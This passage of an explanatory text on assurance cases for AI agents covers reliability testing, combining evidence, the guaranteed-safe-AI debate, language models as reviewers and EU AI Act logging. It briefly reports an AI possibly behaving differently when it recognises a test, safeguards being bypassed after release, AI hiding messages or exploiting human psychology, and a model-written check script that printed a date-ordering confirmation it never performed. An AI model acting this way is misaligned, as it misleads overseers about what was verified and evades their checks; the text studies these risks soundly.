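trials without a failure. If one of them fails, the number needed rises to about 4,700. The same calculation applies to false alarms. Wang and colleagues' system accepted all six sound changes that it should have accepted at once, which is compatible with wrongly rejecting up to 39% of them.

The 9.8% is a share of *hazardous* changes. If one proposed change in 100 is hazardous, that would mean about one bad commit per 1,000 proposals. This is only an illustration, because the 29 cases weren't a random sample.

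Testing alone is impractical when failures must be very rare. Airliners are allowed no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and a billion hours of testing would take around 115,000 years. Engineers therefore combine testing with other reasons to trust the design. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers who are already 95% confident that a system has no critical faults can predict about $10n$ more failure-free hours after seeing $n$.

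That earlier confidence has to come from a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Nobody has this for a large language model, but the shop can have it for a short gate program and an ordinary database, which is a strong reason to put the refund limits there. If the shop later replaces the model, its test results for the gate still apply, but it needs new tests of what the agent tells customers.

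### Combining the links

The customer who reads "Your refund has been issued" needs the report, receipt and world links all to hold. Suppose that 98% of refund messages match the transcript. Among those, the database agrees with the transcript in 97% of cases, and among the ones that pass both checks, the money arrives in 95%. Then all three links hold with probability

$$0.98 \times 0.97 \times 0.95 \approx 0.90.$$

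Out of 10,000 such messages, about 970 would have at least one broken link, although no single link fails more than 5% of the time. Making the agent's reports perfect would raise the probability that every link holds from about 0.90 to only 0.92, while raising the last link's reliability from 0.95 to 0.99 would bring it to 0.94.

The multiplication is exact because each figure covers only the cases that passed the earlier links. If the shop had measured each link over all messages, the result would depend on how often failures fell on the same message. It would be 0.90 if they never did and 0.95 if all the other failures fell on messages whose money also failed to arrive.

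Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied a real argument with this structure, about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. Its conclusion was that the developer would take a dangerous system out of service within a week. That required detecting a new kind of attack within a day, updating the safety case within five days, and shutting the system down within one more day. Their estimates for the three steps were 48%, 81% and 56%, which multiply to 22%. They also found that doubt remained about the detection step, because evidence that monitoring can detect an attack doesn't show that it will do so within a day.

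When two pieces of evidence support the same claim, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the doubts, since it would be wrong to multiply the confidences. If testing leaves a 5% doubt and an independent code analysis leaves 10%, together they leave 0.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply the remaining 99.5% confidence by their confidence that the two methods are independent. If that is 90%, the result is 89.55%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. Extra evidence in favour shouldn't lower confidence, so a better minimum here is 95%, the figure for the stronger method.

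Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in an assurance case and found that all of them could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby's own approach requires the argument to be sound before anyone assigns numbers, and uses the numbers mainly to compare options and find weak points.

### Proving safety inside a model of the world

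Some researchers want to replace much of this testing with proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes three components. A *world model* describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a *specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then either proves that the system meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability of harm, in both cases assuming the world model is accurate.

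In the small kettle order example, the world model consists of the four order states and three actions, the specification is "the shop never pays back more than the customer paid", and the verifier is a program that checks every reachable state.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can't give the same assurance, because testers may miss a serious fault and an AI system might recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. They also cite the history of bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade when built in the 1870s. The rate fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers developed a better theory.

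In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, which the verifier can't do because it only works inside the model. In the kettle example, the proof remains valid even if the returned box is empty.

Ammann (2025) argues in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* that the model has to be right but doesn't have to be precise. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a guarantee without predicting the actual temperature. Ammann suggests that we could rule out a dangerous virus without simulating a human body, by showing that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. This cautious test would also reject some useful gene therapies. It assumes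 that a virus can cause harm only by entering cells in this way, and that assumption needs experimental support.

Ammann also proposes monitoring the system in use and switching to a simpler, more cautious controller if observations differ from the model's predictions. In the discussion below the post, Hatfield-Dodds replied that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That goes too far, because a guarantee that depends on a condition is more useful when someone checks the condition, but the word "guaranteed" does overstate what the method can deliver.

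Their deeper disagreement is about scope. Ammann considers the approach suitable for power grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify. Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters cite narrow, well-understood systems to show the method is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to show why it matters. Another commenter asked how anyone could model human psychology cautiously enough to stop an AI from exploiting it. Ammann's post offers a partial answer. If the system must prove that its solution is the only correct one, it can only give that solution or decline, which leaves almost no room for a hidden message. But few everyday tasks have only one correct solution.

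Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the original paper, would make the world model smaller. For example, a DNA synthesis machine could refuse any sequence that isn't on an approved list. The proof then has to cover only the machine, and a safety board decides what goes on the list. A refund gate divides the work in the same way, with a program enforcing the rule and people remaining responsible for its content.

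AI systems have become much better at writing proofs since that exchange, which helps with the verifier but doesn't answer the objection to the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models whose error they can measure as they go. Measuring the error helps, but the measurements come from past situations, and the next one may be different. In an assurance case, "the world model is accurate enough" is therefore a sub-claim that needs observations to support it, like sub-claims D and E for the refund agent.

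### Language models as reviewers

Reviewing hundreds of pages of argument in an assurance case is slow, so researchers have tried giving the work to language models. Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules and used them to instruct GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now old models. The reviews were fairly good, and DeepSeek-R1's were the best. But the models sometimes invented problems or gave advice too general to use, and Yu and colleagues conclude that people still have to refine the reviews. Their scores for coherence, usefulness and informativeness don't measure what share of a case's real faults a review finds.

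Models can also generate doubts for people to consider. One sensible doubt about the case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN was that it relied entirely on a single set of monitors to detect stray particles.

It is hard to tell how good such doubts are in general, because experts disagree. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed two experts' ratings of 171 generated doubts about the collider and a car's cruise control. The experts scored how well each doubt identified the flaw, its location and the reason it mattered. The analysis uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

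$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The experts agreed on the reasons for the cruise-control doubts in 42 of 75 cases, or 56%. Chance alone would give about 57%, so kappa was slightly below zero. The highest kappa on any measure was 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to predict the ratings, and it reached an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 means no missed or wrong labels. But they trained it on doubts that the two experts had rated the same way, which are probably easier to rate. The program may be more consistent than the experts, but its ratings could still be wrong.

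A program can check an argument's structure more reliably than its content, but only if it actually performs the check. In *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, Bowers and Ludäscher had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn 164 pages of legal briefs into a network of 40 arguments, with 52 attacks and 40 supporting links. Claude also wrote a script to check the network. The script confirms that every link leads to an existing argument. It also prints that the order of the arguments in time is consistent, but the published code never compares dates, so the same message would appear for any network with intact links. Anyone who uses a model to review an assurance case should test that model on a case with known faults.

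### What the law requires of logs

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may pose a risk and monitor the system in use. Both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months unless other laws set a different period.

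High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring, emergency medical triage, and safety functions in certain regulated products. A shop's refund agent would normally fall outside these categories. For most high-risk systems, the Act doesn't list the fields a log must contain. However, logs for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

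As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. A company should therefore check the Act's current consolidated text for the date that applies to it.

A log that meets these duties can still be weak evidence in an assurance case. If the shop's log contains only the agent's calls and the tools' receipts, it can't show whether the gate applied the right rule or whether a refund row existed afterwards. To support sub-claims B and C, each entry should also include the rule's version, the values the gate read, its decision, and the database row that a separate program read after the change. The case also needs the bank's records for sub-claim D and a note of who opened the box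 and what was inside for sub-claim E.
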